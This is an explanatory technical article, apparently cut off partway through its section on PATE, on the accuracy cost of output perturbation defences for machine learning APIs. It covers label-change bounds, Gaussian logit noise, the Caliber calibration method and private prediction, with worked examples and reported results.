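# The accuracy cost of output perturbation defences: what can be guaranteed and what is measured

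## What does an output perturbation defence change, and how is its cost to users measured?

An output perturbation defence protects a machine learning model that a provider keeps on its own servers and offers to customers through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs send inputs and get answers back. The provider runs the model as usual, then alters the scores or the label before sending them out. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. The altered answers are less useful to someone who wants to copy the model or probe it for secrets. They can also be less useful to customers who only want a correct answer, so a provider considering such a defence would like to know in advance how much worse the answers will be.

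Most of the research deals with classifiers, which sort an input into one of K classes, and these defences are easiest to understand in that setting.

### One query, from logits to the served answer

Take a photo classifier with three classes: cat, fox and dog. For a given picture the network computes one raw score per class. Researchers call these scores logits. Suppose they come out at 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for fox and 1.0 for dog. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

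pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

That gives about 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for fox and 0.035 for dog. Cat has the highest score, so it is the top-1 label, and the margin is the 1.0 difference between its logit and fox's. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter, and the margin determines how much the logits can be perturbed before the label changes.

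A defence can perturb the output at any point on this path. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add Gaussian noise to the logits before the softmax. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, add a computed penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities after the softmax, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, edit the probability vector itself, keeping its entries non-negative and their sum equal to one. If an API returns only a label, the defence can alter only that label. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests a defence that flips the predicted class with a probability of 10%, and such flips directly affect the error rate. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write the general case as M(x) + ε(x), the model's answer plus a perturbation that may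 depend on the input.

In the photo example, suppose the noise lowers the cat logit by 0.4 and raises fox by 0.5 and dog by 0.2. The margin shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1, and the API returns roughly 0.501 for cat, 0.453 for fox and 0.045 for dog. The label is still cat, but with much lower confidence. A slightly unluckier draw, −0.7 on cat and +0.6 on fox, changes the label to fox, and the API returns 0.408, 0.551 and 0.041.

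How much of the perturbation a customer notices depends on what the API returns. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes APIs that return only the label, those that return a probability for every class, and those that add an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. Language-model services return text and optionally log-probabilities, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

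A provider can also treat the label and the scores separately. The defence in *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) takes the label from the original logits, then sets the highest logit to zero and adds Gaussian noise to the scores it returns. This leaves label accuracy unchanged, but a customer who ignores the label and picks the highest returned score may well get a different class. Measured accuracy therefore depends on whether it is computed from the label or the scores.

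### What providers hope to prevent

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a large number of inputs and trains a copy, called the surrogate, on the answers. Full probability vectors (soft labels) give a surrogate more information than top-1 labels alone (hard labels), because they show which wrong classes came close. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of campaigns that used more than 16 million API interactions, from about 24,000 accounts, to try to reproduce the abilities of its Claude models.

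Attackers can also use scores to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because a model tends to behave a little differently on records it was trained on. This attack is called membership inference. A third use of the scores is to find adversarial inputs, which are images or files changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues describe two ways to do this without access to the weights. The attacker can estimate from the model's answers in which direction to change the input, or train a surrogate model, attack that, and hope the same input fools the original. Noise on the scores interferes with both methods.

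Which honest users are harmed depends on whether the provider perturbs every answer or only some. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, assume that the provider cannot tell a thief from a customer, so their defence perturbs every answer and affects all honest users. Wang and colleagues assume a detector that flags suspicious accounts, and they perturb only the answers sent to those accounts. This harms only the customers flagged by mistake, but it harms them as much as perturbing every answer would.

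### The other meaning of the term

In differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can influence what a procedure releases, "output perturbation" means adding noise to the output of training, the weights, rather than to the model's answers. The algorithm of that name in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) trains a model, adds a random vector to the learned weights and releases the sum. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) uses the same definition. *DP-UTIL* (2021) covers both ideas, calling noise on the weights output perturbation and noise on the answers prediction perturbation.

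Adding noise to a model's weights affects accuracy differently from perturbing its outputs at query time. Noise on the weights is added once, before anyone queries the model, and affects every later answer. Its size has to match how far the weights could move if one training record changed. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) explains that researchers can work this out only for fairly simple models, such as linear regression. A query-time defence can use the clean scores for each input, so it can change them less when the margin between the top classes is narrow, and it can leave the predicted label unchanged. Bounds for one kind of defence do not apply to the other, even when the papers use the same phrase in their titles.

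### Five measures of the cost

Write p for the clean probability vector and q for the served one.

| Measure | Definition | Matters most to |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy minus served accuracy, in percentage points | people who read the label and act on it |
| Agreement | share of inputs whose served label equals the clean label | people who built a system around the clean model's behaviour |
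| ℓ1 distortion | Σᵢ \|pᵢ − qᵢ\|, between 0 and 2 | people who pass the scores on to other software |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), from 0 upwards | people who use the whole distribution, small probabilities included |
| Calibration error | average gap between stated confidence and actual hit rate | people who decide by confidence, for example when to call in a human |

Agreement compares the served label with the clean model's label, while accuracy compares it with the true label. If the defence changes the label on an input that the clean model got wrong, agreement falls but accuracy does not. The meaning of "fidelity" varies between papers. Oliynyk and colleagues use it for agreement between a surrogate and its target, while Ullah and Khojasteh use "served fidelity" for a KL divergence.

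ℓ1 distortion is a stand-in. Tang and colleagues chose it because customers do different things with scores, such as spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data, and each use would have its own measure of harm. It does have a concrete reading: half the ℓ1 distance is the most by which the probability of any group of classes can have moved. In the first noisy draw for the photo the distance is about 0.41, so no group of classes gained or lost more than about 0.20. It is a poor guide to labels, though. That draw left the label intact, whereas moving from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) costs a distance of only 0.02 and changes the answer.

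KL divergence, another measure of the same shifts, grows very large when the served vector gives almost no probability to a class that had substantial probability in the clean vector. In the first noisy draw it is about 0.09. Ullah and Khojasteh's defence, at the strength they recommend, has an average KL of 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. Its accuracy drop there is zero, so a customer who reads only labels loses nothing, but one who uses the full vector to estimate risk gets considerably altered probabilities.

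To compute calibration error, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by the probability of the top class, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a model is right nine times out of ten when it reports 0.9, and a defence serves those same answers at 0.6, the labels are unchanged but the calibration error in that bin rises from zero to 30 percentage points. A defence can also reduce calibration error, since many classifiers are overconfident. Ullah and Khojasteh's model for CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, gives its top class a median probability above 0.99999, although 7.3% of its answers are wrong. Lowering those scores could improve calibration while making ℓ1 distortion and KL divergence worse, because those two metrics measure distance from the clean vector,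 whether or not its probabilities were accurate.

### Why the drop cannot exceed the share of changed labels

Most accuracy bounds for these defences rest on a piece of bookkeeping. A perturbation can do three things to accuracy's raw material. Let L be the share of inputs on which it turns a correct label into a wrong one, G the share on which it turns a wrong label into the correct one, and W the share on which it replaces one wrong label with another. All other inputs keep their label. The inputs that are right at the end are those that were right at the start, less the ones lost, plus the ones gained:

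served accuracy = clean accuracy − L + G

The accuracy drop is therefore L − G. The share of changed labels, which is one minus agreement, is L + G + W. None of these shares can be negative, so

accuracy drop ≤ L ≤ share of changed labels.

Ten inputs make it concrete.

| Inputs | True label | Clean label | Served label | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | cat | cat | cat | no change |
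| 7 and 8 | fox | fox | cat | two lost |
| 9 | dog | fox | dog | one gained |
| 10 | dog | cat | fox | no change |

The clean model gets eight of ten right, or 80%. The served output gets seven right, so the drop is 10 points. Four labels change, so agreement is 60% and the bound allows a drop of up to 40 points. For a defence that draws random noise, the same equation holds for each draw and therefore for the average over draws.

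A ceiling on accuracy loss that is four times too high can still be useful, because a provider can compute it without true labels. Those are unknown for live traffic, but the provider has both the clean and the served label for every query and can count the mismatches. If 0.5% of labels changed last week, accuracy on that week's traffic fell by at most half a percentage point, whatever queries customers sent.

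The share of labels a defence changes is an upper bound on the accuracy it loses, but the actual loss can be much smaller. Ullah and Khojasteh also tested an earlier form of their defence that does not protect labels. At a moderate strength on CIFAR-100, it changed 26.1% of the labels and lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. The 13.9-point gap between these figures equals 2G + W, where G is the share of inputs that gained a correct answer and W is the share that changed from one wrong label to another. At most about 7% of inputs can therefore have gained a correct answer, and between 12.2% and about 19.2% lost one. On CIFAR-10, the same strength changed 14.8% of labels and lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, a gap of only 3.5 points. The gap can never exceed twice the clean model's error rate, because G and W count only inputs that the clean model already got wrong. That error rate is almost 29%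 on CIFAR-100 and about 7% on CIFAR-10.

Luck does not fully explain the label changes that correct errors. Perturbations first flip predictions with narrow margins, and a disproportionate share of those were already wrong. In another of Ullah and Khojasteh's tests, the true class was the runner-up on 68% of the misclassified CIFAR-10 inputs whose label flipped, and on 33% of those in CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues also separate the inputs that the clean model gets right from those it gets wrong when they bound the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise.

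A small accuracy drop does not mean that few labels changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a company replaces one image classifier with another. The arithmetic is the same, with a new model in place of a perturbation. Yan and colleagues call changes from right to wrong negative flips and changes from wrong to right positive flips. Two copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, both scored 78.3% on the ImageNet benchmark but gave different labels to 10.4% of the images. Because their accuracy was equal, the two kinds of flip balanced, so up to 5.2% of images went from right to wrong with no drop in accuracy. Yan and colleagues point out that such new mistakes can break software that companies have built on top of the old model. Customers with such software therefore need to know the agreement between the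 old and new labels.

### Four forms of guarantee

"This defence costs at most one point of accuracy" can mean quite different things, depending on what the claim ranges over.

An accuracy guarantee can hold for every query. Tang and colleagues require that each served vector lie within a fixed ℓ1 distance of the clean one and keep the same top label. Ullah and Khojasteh prove that their final method never changes the top label of any input that has a unique one, and they stress that this holds for each query and "not in expectation". Across 360 test configurations, the largest accuracy difference they saw was about a millionth of a percentage point. One test image is worth a hundredth of a point, so the difference is rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. This kind of guarantee holds regardless of who sends a query or what it contains, but it is relative to the clean model. If the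 clean model does badly on unfamiliar photos, the served output does exactly as badly.

A provider that adds random noise can usually guarantee only that labels are preserved with high probability, and the meaning of that guarantee depends on whether the probability applies to one query or to many. If each label independently has a 99% chance of surviving the noise, then over 1,000 queries the expected number of changed labels is ten, the chance that none changes is about 1 in 23,000, and there is a 99% chance that no more than 18 change. These figures all describe the same defence. The effect on users also depends on whether the provider draws fresh noise for each query or derives the noise from the input, as some do to stop attackers from averaging it away. With input-derived noise, a customer whose photo is mislabelled because of the noise will get the same wrong answer every time they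 submit it.

An average over a distribution of inputs is weaker still. In *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022), the server's utility depends on the average loss between the clean answers and the returned ones. Average agreement of 99% is compatible with perfect agreement on 95% of the traffic and 80% agreement on the remaining 5%, which need not be a random selection. When Wang and colleagues set their noise so that a model kept three quarters of its clean accuracy, 39.1% of labels flipped on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Among the fifth of questions with the narrowest margins, 59.8% flipped, which is closer to what people who mostly send hard cases would see.

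The last kind of figure is measured on a test set, with no theorem behind it. Orekondy and colleagues report that their defence cut the accuracy of stolen models by 30 to 53% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while lowering the defended model's own test accuracy by 1 to 2%. These results describe only the test images. If we assume the test set is a random sample of the traffic, ordinary statistics can extend them to other inputs. Wang and colleagues put the sampling error of accuracy on 2,000 inputs at about one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages that makes no assumption about the model, gives a margin of about three points at 95% confidence for 2,000 inputs, and about 1.4 points for 10,000.

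The accuracy drop can be measured more precisely than either accuracy if the evaluator runs the clean and served versions on the same inputs. Only inputs whose correctness changes contribute to the difference, so the error depends only on their share, L + G. If the defence changes correctness on 2% of inputs, the standard error of the measured drop on 2,000 inputs is about 0.3 points, a third of what it is for accuracy alone. Comparing a clean score from one test set with a served score from another loses this advantage.

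## How much accuracy does random noise on the scores cost?

The simplest output perturbation defence, which Wang and colleagues use in Caliber, adds a separate Gaussian random number to every logit, with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the provider picks. An exact formula gives the chance that this noise changes the label of a single input, using only the clean logits and σ. The effect on accuracy over many inputs is harder to calculate, because some of the changed labels correct a mistake.

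### The chance that one label survives

Take an input whose clean logits have a single highest value, at class a, and call every other class a rival. Rival j trails by a gap gⱼ, the top logit minus its own, and the smallest gap is the margin. Write the noise on class k as σξₖ, where ξₖ is a standard normal draw (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Rival j overtakes the top class when its noise exceeds the top class's noise by more than the gap. The label therefore survives when

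ξⱼ − ξₐ < gⱼ / σ for every rival j.

These conditions overlap, because ξₐ appears in all of them: an unlucky draw for the top class helps every rival at once. Wang and colleagues get round this by holding ξₐ at a fixed value u. The rivals' draws are then independent of one another, and rival j stays behind with probability Φ(gⱼ/σ + u), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. Multiplying over the rivals, and then averaging over u with the normal density φ(u) as the weight, gives the survival probability:

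π(σ) = ∫ φ(u) · ∏ⱼ Φ(gⱼ/σ + u) du

For a fixed set of draws, raising σ shrinks every gⱼ/σ, so a condition that has failed can never hold again. Each set of draws therefore has at most one flip threshold, the σ at which some rival first gets ahead, and π falls steadily as σ passes the thresholds of more draws. When σ is close to zero, the scaled gaps are very large and π approaches 1. When σ is very large, the gaps hardly matter and the class with the largest draw wins. Each of the K classes is equally likely to have the largest draw, so π approaches 1/K.

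Measured accuracy also falls towards the level of guessing as the noise grows. *AI Model Modulation with Logits Redistribution* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the same noise to let a provider sell a cheaper, deliberately worse tier of one model. Its ResNet-56 image classifier scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10 without noise, 72.1% at σ = 5 and 20.0% at σ = 20, where guessing would score 10%. On CIFAR-100 it scored 72.6%, 43.6% and 4.6% at the same settings, where guessing would score 1%.

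### A bound that fits on one line

The integral is quick for a computer but awkward to reason with. A looser bound comes from taking the rivals one at a time. The difference between two independent standard normal draws has standard deviation √2, so rival j alone overtakes the top class with probability Φ(−gⱼ/(√2σ)). The label changes only if at least one rival overtakes, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This is the union bound:

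chance of a changed label ≤ Σⱼ Φ(−gⱼ / (√2σ))

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) proves this for a system in which many models vote on a label. The system adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and returns the class with the highest noisy count. The same argument applies when the noise is added to logits instead.

Suppose an input's top class leads two other classes by 2 and 4 logits, and σ = 1. The noise lifts the nearer class above the top one with probability Φ(−1.414), about 7.87%, and the farther class with probability Φ(−2.828), about 0.23%. The label changes whenever either class passes the top one, so it changes at least 7.87% of the time and at most 8.1%, the sum of the two probabilities. The exact figure from the integral is 8.0%.

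| σ | Label survives (exact) | Label changes (exact) | Union bound on a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 60.2% |
| very large | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

The bound is tight when changes are rare and loose when they are common, because it counts a noise draw once for each rival that overtakes on it. This overcounting becomes severe when there are many close rivals. If an input has 99 rivals, all trailing by 2 logits, the sum at σ = 1 is 7.8, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The true chance of a change is about two thirds.

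The exponent in these formulas is easy to misjudge. The PATE paper illustrates how fast Gaussian noise becomes harmless by putting the chance of a changed label at roughly 10⁻⁷ when the gap is 4σ. Its own bound gives 0.0023 for one rival at that distance, or more than two changed labels per thousand queries instead of one per ten million. The probability shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/4), where x is the gap divided by σ, and the illustration omits the division by 4.

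Statisticians had earlier studied the same problem in another form, asking how many samples it takes to pick the best of k populations from noisy averages. *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2017) extends a result of Robbins and Siegmund. When the best population leads every other by Δ, the number of samples needed from each grows like (2σ²/Δ²)·ln(k − 1). Rearranged for a classifier with k classes, this means the label starts to have a fair chance of surviving once the gap to every rival is around σ·√(2 ln(k − 1)), which is 2.1σ for 10 classes, 3.0σ for 100 and 3.7σ for 1,000. The result describes the limit of very many populations and does not depend on the required probability of a correct pick, so it gives only the scale of the gap. The union bound gives a firm guarantee that the label survives at least 99% of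 the time if every rival trails by at least 4.3σ with 10 classes, 5.3σ with 100 or 6.0σ with 1,000.

Both calculations assume that all rival classes are equally far behind, which is the worst case for a given margin. If only one or two rivals are close, the bound is nearly exact even with a thousand classes.

Keeping the top label is also a much weaker requirement than keeping the full ranking. Wang, Ma and colleagues calculated the probability that the ranking survives by multiplying Φ(Δᵢ/(√2σ)) over the gaps Δᵢ between neighbours in the sorted list. They stated the formula as exact because the noise values are independent, but the comparisons are not, since each class in the middle of the list takes part in two of them. The Caliber paper, which builds on that work, presents the product as an approximation. In the example with rivals 2 and 4 behind, both neighbouring gaps are 2. At σ = 1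 the product gives 84.9% and the true figure is 84.3%, so the error is small here. For a customer who reads only the label, the relevant figure is the 92.0% probability that the label survives.

### From one input to a whole test set

Mild noise is very unlikely to change the predicted label of an input with a wide margin, because the chance of a change shrinks faster than exponentially as σ falls. The average chance over a test set does not shrink this way, because a test set nearly always contains some inputs with margins close to zero, and even very slight noise can change their labels.

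*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) works this out for a theoretical model in which a learner's scores are a teacher's scores plus Gaussian noise. Let f(0) be the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of inputs per logit of margin among the closest calls. Averaging the runner-up's chance of overtaking over all margins gives, for small σ,

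share of changed labels ≈ f(0)·σ / √π ≈ 0.56 · f(0) · σ.

Third-placed classes add only a term in σ² to the share of labels changed, because they affect the label only when an input has two classes scoring close to the top one. If 10% of inputs have a margin below one logit, spread evenly, then f(0) = 0.1 and noise of σ = 0.2 changes about 1.1% of labels, and half as much noise changes half as many. A provider can estimate f(0) from clean validation logits by counting the inputs with a small margin.

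Accuracy should fall more slowly than agreement at first. When a sensible model scores two classes nearly equally, either is about as likely to be right, so changing the label gains about as many correct answers as it loses. The net loss comes from inputs with somewhat wider margins, where the top class is more likely to be correct. If the top class's advantage grows in proportion to the margin, the accuracy drop grows with the square of σ.

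Wang and colleagues' ImageNet measurements fit this reasonably well. Their ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 71.8%. Noise of σ = 1.11 lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and noise 2.1 times as strong lowered it by 12.5. A drop proportional to σ would have reached 6.3 points, and one proportional to σ² would have reached 13.3. For a VGG-16 network, the drop grew from 2.5 to 12.8 points when σ rose from 0.80 to 2.03, which is between the linear and quadratic predictions.

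Earlier researchers predicted accuracy by assuming a shape for the scores. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021), Aithal and Li added Gaussian noise to the softmax probabilities instead of the logits to disrupt the search for adversarial inputs. They found almost no loss of accuracy for σ up to 0.02 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The survival formula applies there too, but the gaps are between probabilities and can never exceed 1, so σ = 0.02 on probabilities can't be compared directly with σ = 2 on logits.

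A few months later, in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the same pair raised σ to 0.1 and added noise only when the top probability was below a threshold. To predict the accuracy loss, they modelled the true class's score as a draw from half of a bell curve, with its width set to match the clean accuracy, and the other classes' scores as independent uniform draws. With 1,000 classes, they calculated a loss of about 5% for thresholds above 0.6 and very little for thresholds below 0.4. The ImageNet models they measured also lost near 5% at thresholds above 0.6. At a threshold of 0.3, the models lost about 1%, ranging from 0.5% for ResNet-50 to 1.5% for InceptionV3. A ten-class CIFAR-10 model with 97% clean accuracy lost almost nothing at any threshold.

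The number of classes explains much of that difference. The largest of 999 rivals' noise draws averages 3.2σ, so at σ = 0.1 the noise often raises some class with a true probability near zero to about 0.32. With nine rivals, the largest draw averages 1.5σ. Aithal and Li's assumed distributions reproduce the overall pattern, but they give the same prediction for two models with the same clean accuracy and different margins. The survival integral distinguishes such models because it uses each model's own logits.

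### The accuracy corridor

The accuracy drop is L, the share of inputs that go from right to wrong, minus G, the share that go from wrong to right. For Gaussian noise, L can be calculated exactly from the survival probability, and G has a simple upper bound. Wang and colleagues combine the two into what they call an accuracy corridor.

Let A₀ be the clean accuracy and A(σ) the expected accuracy under noise. If the clean model gets an input right, the served answer is right exactly when the label survives the noise. These inputs therefore contribute A₀·π̄ to A(σ), where π̄ is their average survival probability.

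On the remaining inputs the clean model puts some wrong class on top, and the true class trails it by a deficit h. For the served answer to be right, the true class has to beat every other class, and so in particular it has to beat the one that was on top. That single comparison succeeds with probability Φ(−h/(√2σ)), which is below one half because h is positive. Let β be its average over the misclassified inputs. They contribute at least zero and at most (1 − A₀)·β, hence

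A₀·π̄ ≤ A(σ) ≤ A₀·π̄ + (1 − A₀)·β.

Suppose clean accuracy is 80%, correctly classified inputs keep their label with average probability 0.92, and β is 0.2. Accuracy averaged over the noise is then at least 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6%, and at most 0.20 × 0.2 = 4 points higher, or 77.6%. The defence therefore lowers average accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.4 points.

The floor falls steadily from A₀ to A₀/K as the noise grows, because every survival probability does. Accuracy itself may not fall steadily. For example, if a model's correct answers all have huge margins and its mistakes are all near-ties with the true class, a little noise leaves the correct answers unchanged and corrects up to half of the mistakes, so accuracy rises. The corridor permits this because its ceiling can lie above the clean accuracy, but it limits the gain to less than half the clean error rate.

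A provider with labelled data can get a tighter result than the corridor. The conditioning argument behind the survival formula works for any class a; only the proof that π falls requires a to be the top class. Applying the formula to the true class, with negative gaps wherever it trails, therefore gives the exact probability that the true class wins. Averaging this probability over a labelled set gives the expected accuracy as a single number instead of a range. The corridor's advantage is that it separates the damage from the lucky repairs, and so shows how far accuracy can stray from a quantity that only ever falls.

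Wang and colleagues computed the corridor for seventeen CIFAR classifiers and eight language models on MMLU, at noise levels where each model kept 85% of its clean accuracy.

| Task | Width of the corridor |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 to 3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 to 8 points |
| MMLU | 6 to 14 points |

The width of the range increases with the clean error rate, since only misclassified inputs contribute to it. On CIFAR-100 and MMLU the width is roughly a quarter of that rate. The range is more informative when it is narrow relative to the accuracy loss. A CIFAR-10 model with 93% clean accuracy loses 14 points at this setting, so a range 2 to 3 points wide gives a good estimate of the loss. A language model with 67% clean accuracy loses 10 points, and from a range of 6 to 14 points the provider learns little more than that there is a real loss.

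Measured accuracy stayed inside the corridor at every setting they tried. This result checks the code more than the mathematics, because a theorem guarantees that expected accuracy on a given set of inputs lies within the corridor. Accuracy measured on those inputs and averaged over enough noise draws can fall outside only through a programming error or bad luck in the draws.

### Choosing the noise for a target accuracy

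A provider usually has a target accuracy in mind and needs the σ that produces it, which varies a good deal between models. Wang and colleagues needed σ = 4.32 to bring ResNet-50 down to about 50% accuracy on ImageNet, but only σ = 2.47 for ViT-B/16, an image model built on the transformer architecture, even though its clean accuracy was higher (85.7% against 80.9%). Logits have no fixed scale, so one network may spread its scores over a wide range while another makes the same decisions with scores packed close together.

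Caliber corrects for this by measuring noise relative to each model's median margin, S, which the provider computes on clean validation inputs. It expresses noise as v = σ²/S², so v = 1 means the noise has a standard deviation equal to S. For a ResNet-110 trained on half of CIFAR-100's training images, S was 3.53 logits on the test set and 3.55 on the 25,000 training images held back from it, so two samples of the same kind of data gave nearly the same scale.

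Accuracy needs rescaling too, because models start from different levels and all end at guessing. Wang and colleagues use the fraction of the range that is left:

Ã = (A − 1/K) / (A₀ − 1/K)

This is 1 without noise and 0 at chance. Plotted against v, it stays flat for mild noise, drops quickly once σ becomes comparable to the margins, and then levels off. They fit this shape with a logistic curve:

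Ã(v) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v/v₅₀)ᵖ)

Here v₅₀ is the noise level at which the curve has come halfway down, p controls how steep the drop is, and c is a small leftover at strong noise. Least squares sets the three numbers from a single clean pass over the validation inputs, since a computer can add noise to the stored logits as often as it likes without running the model again. The curve then turns around algebraically: given a target Ã*, the noise is

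v* = v₅₀ · ((1 − Ã*) / (Ã* − c))^(1/p), and σ = S·√v*.

Suppose clean accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test is 72% and the target is 80% of that, or 57.6%. The rescaled target is (57.6 − 25)/(72 − 25) = 0.694. With settings made up for convenience, v₅₀ = 1, p = 1, c = 0 and S = 2, the formula gives v* = 0.442 and σ = 1.33.

The logistic curve is an empirical fit, whereas the corridor is a theorem that limits how far accuracy can be from a falling line. As σ grows without limit, accuracy must approach 1/K, but a logistic curve with c above zero levels off slightly higher. Over the range Wang and colleagues tested, the curve explains about 99.8% of the variance for each vision model. They chose it over a stretched exponential, which predicted too much accuracy loss at low noise.

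### How close the calibration comes

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 34 combinations of model and dataset. Eight used language models from five families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on 2,000 MMLU questions each. Their scores were the logits of the answer letters, so each question was a small classification problem. One combination used a model that reads both images and text, on 1,500 questions from the science benchmark ScienceQA. The other 25 used image classifiers on 2,000 images each: six on CIFAR-10, eleven on CIFAR-100 and eight on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy under noise over 32 to 64 sets of random draws.

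The errors below are relative to the target, so a 1% error on a target of 50% accuracy is half a point.

| Method | Models | Mean error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one curve per model | 25 image classifiers | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Accuracy, one curve per model | 8 language models | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy, one curve per model | 1 image-and-text model | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Agreement, no curve | 17 CIFAR classifiers and 8 language models | 0.08% | 0.27% |

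With 2,000 inputs, errors below one per cent are too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but the larger ones are not just noise. For the nine models that answer questions, all the errors are positive at the 90% target and negative at the 70% target. Sampling noise would tend to produce errors of both signs at each target, so the logistic shape is probably slightly wrong in the same way for all nine models. A provider that needed more precision could adjust σ after a trial run, or use the exact probability that the true class wins.

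Wang and colleagues list individual results for the 19 classifiers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and none misses its target by more than 2.7%. The worst image result, 5.0%, must therefore come from one of the six CIFAR-10 models, whose individual results they omit for lack of space. The 19 average 0.8%, so the overall average of 1.1% implies an average of roughly 2% for CIFAR-10.

The provider doesn't need a curve to choose σ for a target agreement, because π(σ) is exact and always falls as σ rises. The provider averages π(σ) over its validation inputs and adjusts σ until the average matches the target. Each target between 1/K and 1 has exactly one matching σ, and the procedure needs no true labels. For targets from 90% down to 60%, the remaining error is about what we would expect from checking the answer with only 64 random draws per model. That precision holds for the logits the provider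 used. A fresh sample of 2,000 inputs from the same source would have a somewhat different mix of margins, which at a target of 90% could shift the average by up to about 0.7 points (one standard error).

Tuning the noise to an agreement target does not determine accuracy as precisely as it determines agreement. On CIFAR-100, noise that kept three quarters of clean accuracy changed 42.6% of labels. It changed about 35% of labels even among the four fifths of inputs with the widest margins, so at this strength fairly confident predictions often change too.

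### One curve for many models

Fitting a curve requires labelled validation data for every model. Wang and colleagues also tried fitting one curve per task on a group of models and then reusing it. Applying it to a new model would require only that model's median margin S, and its clean accuracy if the target is a share of clean accuracy.

To test this, they left out each model in turn, fitted the curve on the others and used it to calibrate the one left out. The mean error was 3.7% on CIFAR-10, 8.8% on CIFAR-100 and 8.2% on MMLU, several times the error of individual curves. At a target accuracy of 50%, an 8.8% error is more than four percentage points. The error also varied widely between models. On CIFAR-100, it was about 12% when a ResNet was left out, but only 1 to 2% for VGG-13 and RepVGG-A0. On MMLU, it was 11 to 13% for the Qwen models and about 3% for Mistral and Phi.

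Leaving a model out causes little of this error. When the shared curve was fitted to every model, the errors were still 3.3%, 8.0% and 7.2%. They remain because a single number cannot describe a whole distribution of margins. Two models with the same median margin can have different shares of near-ties, which determine how much damage mild noise does. The gaps to the third and fourth classes also differ between architectures, and they matter more as the noise grows.

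Using the mean margin instead of the median noticeably reduced the errors of the shared curves, to 2.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.2% on CIFAR-100 and 4.3% on MMLU. Wang and colleagues had chosen the median because a few ambiguous inputs cannot distort it, but this protection was unnecessary in their tests, where repeated samples of 2,000 inputs gave almost the same error with either statistic. The choice does not matter for individual curves, because the fit absorbs any change of scale.

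## What does the noise cost when a privacy guarantee sets its size?

In Caliber, the provider starts from a target accuracy and works back to the noise. A provider that guarantees privacy for its training records must instead add enough noise to meet the guarantee and accept the resulting accuracy. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which has two parameters, ε and δ. For any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers, the probability of an answer in that set under one training set is at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus δ. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Providers choose a tiny δ, such as 10⁻⁵, which is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails.

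Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, applied this requirement to a model's answers instead of its weights. The whole exchange between customers and the API must satisfy the inequality, even if each query depends on earlier answers. Researchers call this private prediction.

As with noise on the weights, the size of the noise depends on how far one training record could move the output. Nobody has a practical way to bound this for neural networks, so most methods build a system whose design guarantees a bound.

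### Models that vote

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known such system, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). The provider splits the sensitive data into separate parts and trains one model, a "teacher", on each. For every query the teachers vote, and the API adds noise to the vote counts and returns the class with the highest noisy count. Each training record is in only one part, so it can influence only one vote. Changing that vote lowers one count by one and raises another by one, whatever kind of model the teachers are.

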